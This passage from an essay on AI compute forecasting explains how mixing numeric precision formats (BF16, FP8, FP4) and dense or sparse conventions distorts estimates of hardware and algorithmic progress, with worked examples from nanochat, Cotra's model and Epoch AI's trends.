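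In NVIDIA's training test on the GB200, switching from BF16 to MXFP8 doubled the peak rate but made training only 1.32 times as fast. A forecast that counts this switch twice, as a factor of 2 for hardware and another 1.32 for algorithms, gives 2.64, which is twice the true gain. A forecaster can get the correct 1.32 by counting the doubled peak rate as hardware progress and lowering utilisation to match, or by leaving the format out of the hardware series and counting the measured gain as a separate improvement.

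Dividing a cost reduction between hardware and algorithms is difficult even when the number format stays the same. The essay examines nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at about a 600th of the training cost. It suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six, learning algorithms for five, optimisation for 2.5 and data for eight. The hardware factor comes from Epoch AI's trend of 30% a year.

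Counting operations gives a different split of the 600-fold total. By the essay's figures, GPT-2 took 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, and nanochat took eight H100s for three hours. At 16-bit peaks of 123 and 989 teraFLOP/s per chip, the hardware could have performed 28 times as many operations in the GPT-2 run as in the nanochat run. Everything other than hardware therefore contributed a factor of 28, not the 100 implied by the essay's last three factors. At the quoted prices, cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 21. A forecaster who multiplied that 21 by the essay's 100 would get 2,100 instead of 600.

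### Units in a Monte Carlo model

A Monte Carlo model draws a value for every uncertain input, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times to get a range of outcomes. Cotra's model has a full distribution only for the compute that training requires, and uses single values for price, spending and algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, criticised these single values for making the model overconfident. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report* makes the same objection.

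Other models use ranges. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model assumes algorithmic progress of 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. This is annual growth of 1.6-fold to 4.5-fold, which includes Crox's 3.0 but not Cotra's 1.3. The tournament's superforecasters gave 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold, mostly below the model's range.

For hardware, adding a range isn't sufficient, because the compute a model requires and the compute a developer can buy have to be in the same unit. If researchers estimate the requirement from models trained in 16 bits, the supply has to be in 16-bit operations or their equivalent:

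equivalent rate = peak rate × utilisation of that peak × value of one operation

NVIDIA's GB200 test and the experiments on low-precision training supply these figures for a model with 8 billion parameters, in teraFLOP/s.

| Format | Peak | Utilisation | Value of one operation | 16-bit-equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2,500 | 46.6% | 1 | 1,170 |
| MXFP8 | 5,000 | 30.8% | 0.94 | 1,450 |
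| NVFP4 | 10,000 | 18.5% | 0.63 | 1,170 |

The peaks differ by a factor of four, while the equivalent rates differ by a factor of less than 1.3. The values for one operation are rough and come from other training runs, so the ranking of the formats could change. But most of the apparent uncertainty about which format to use disappears once all three factors refer to the same format.

A simulation that draws the factors independently can reintroduce this error. Some runs would combine the FP4 peak with the BF16 utilisation and a value of 1, which makes the rate four times too high. The model should draw the format first, and then draw utilisation and value from ranges for that format.

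The simulation also has to treat uncertainty about a convention differently from ordinary noise. If nobody knows whether a price series used dense or sparse rates, a wrong assumption puts every year in that series off by the same factor. The simulation should therefore choose dense or sparse once per run and use it for all years. Choosing again for each year would let the errors cancel out and make the final range too narrow.

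Naming the format also helps prevent errors in the growth rate. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast of training compute, states its figures in BF16. It compares the roughly 24,000 A100s that trained GPT-4 with a site of 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for 2026. By its estimate, the compute of a leading training system grew about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Rating the Blackwell chips in FP4 and the A100s in BF16 would raise this to 640-fold, or five-fold a year.

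The growth rate of price-performance needs the widest range of all the hardware inputs. For the same chips, the rate is 16% a year without the tensor-core jump and 41% with it. A range between those rates gives anything from a 41-fold to a 5,400-fold gain between 2025 and 2050.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* predicted that compute prices would fall more slowly than Cotra expected, halving every three to four years or longer, and concluded that the forecast date should be both later and more uncertain. A reader replied that more uncertainty also makes very early dates more likely. The same reader added that specialised chips and lower-precision arithmetic could make AI compute get cheaper faster than compute in general, perhaps for ten years, but not permanently.

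Errors in FLOP per dollar can also affect estimates of spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* derives the cost of past training runs from the trend in GPU price-performance. It also forecasts when a single run will cost $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021, a threshold taken from Cotra. It estimates that training costs grow by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, so using a peak rate twice as high, which would halve every cost estimate, would delay that date by about seven months. In a model like Cotra's, which multiplies spending by price-performance, the two errors would cancel if the same doubled rate were used for FLOP per dollar, but not if price-performance came from a series in another format.
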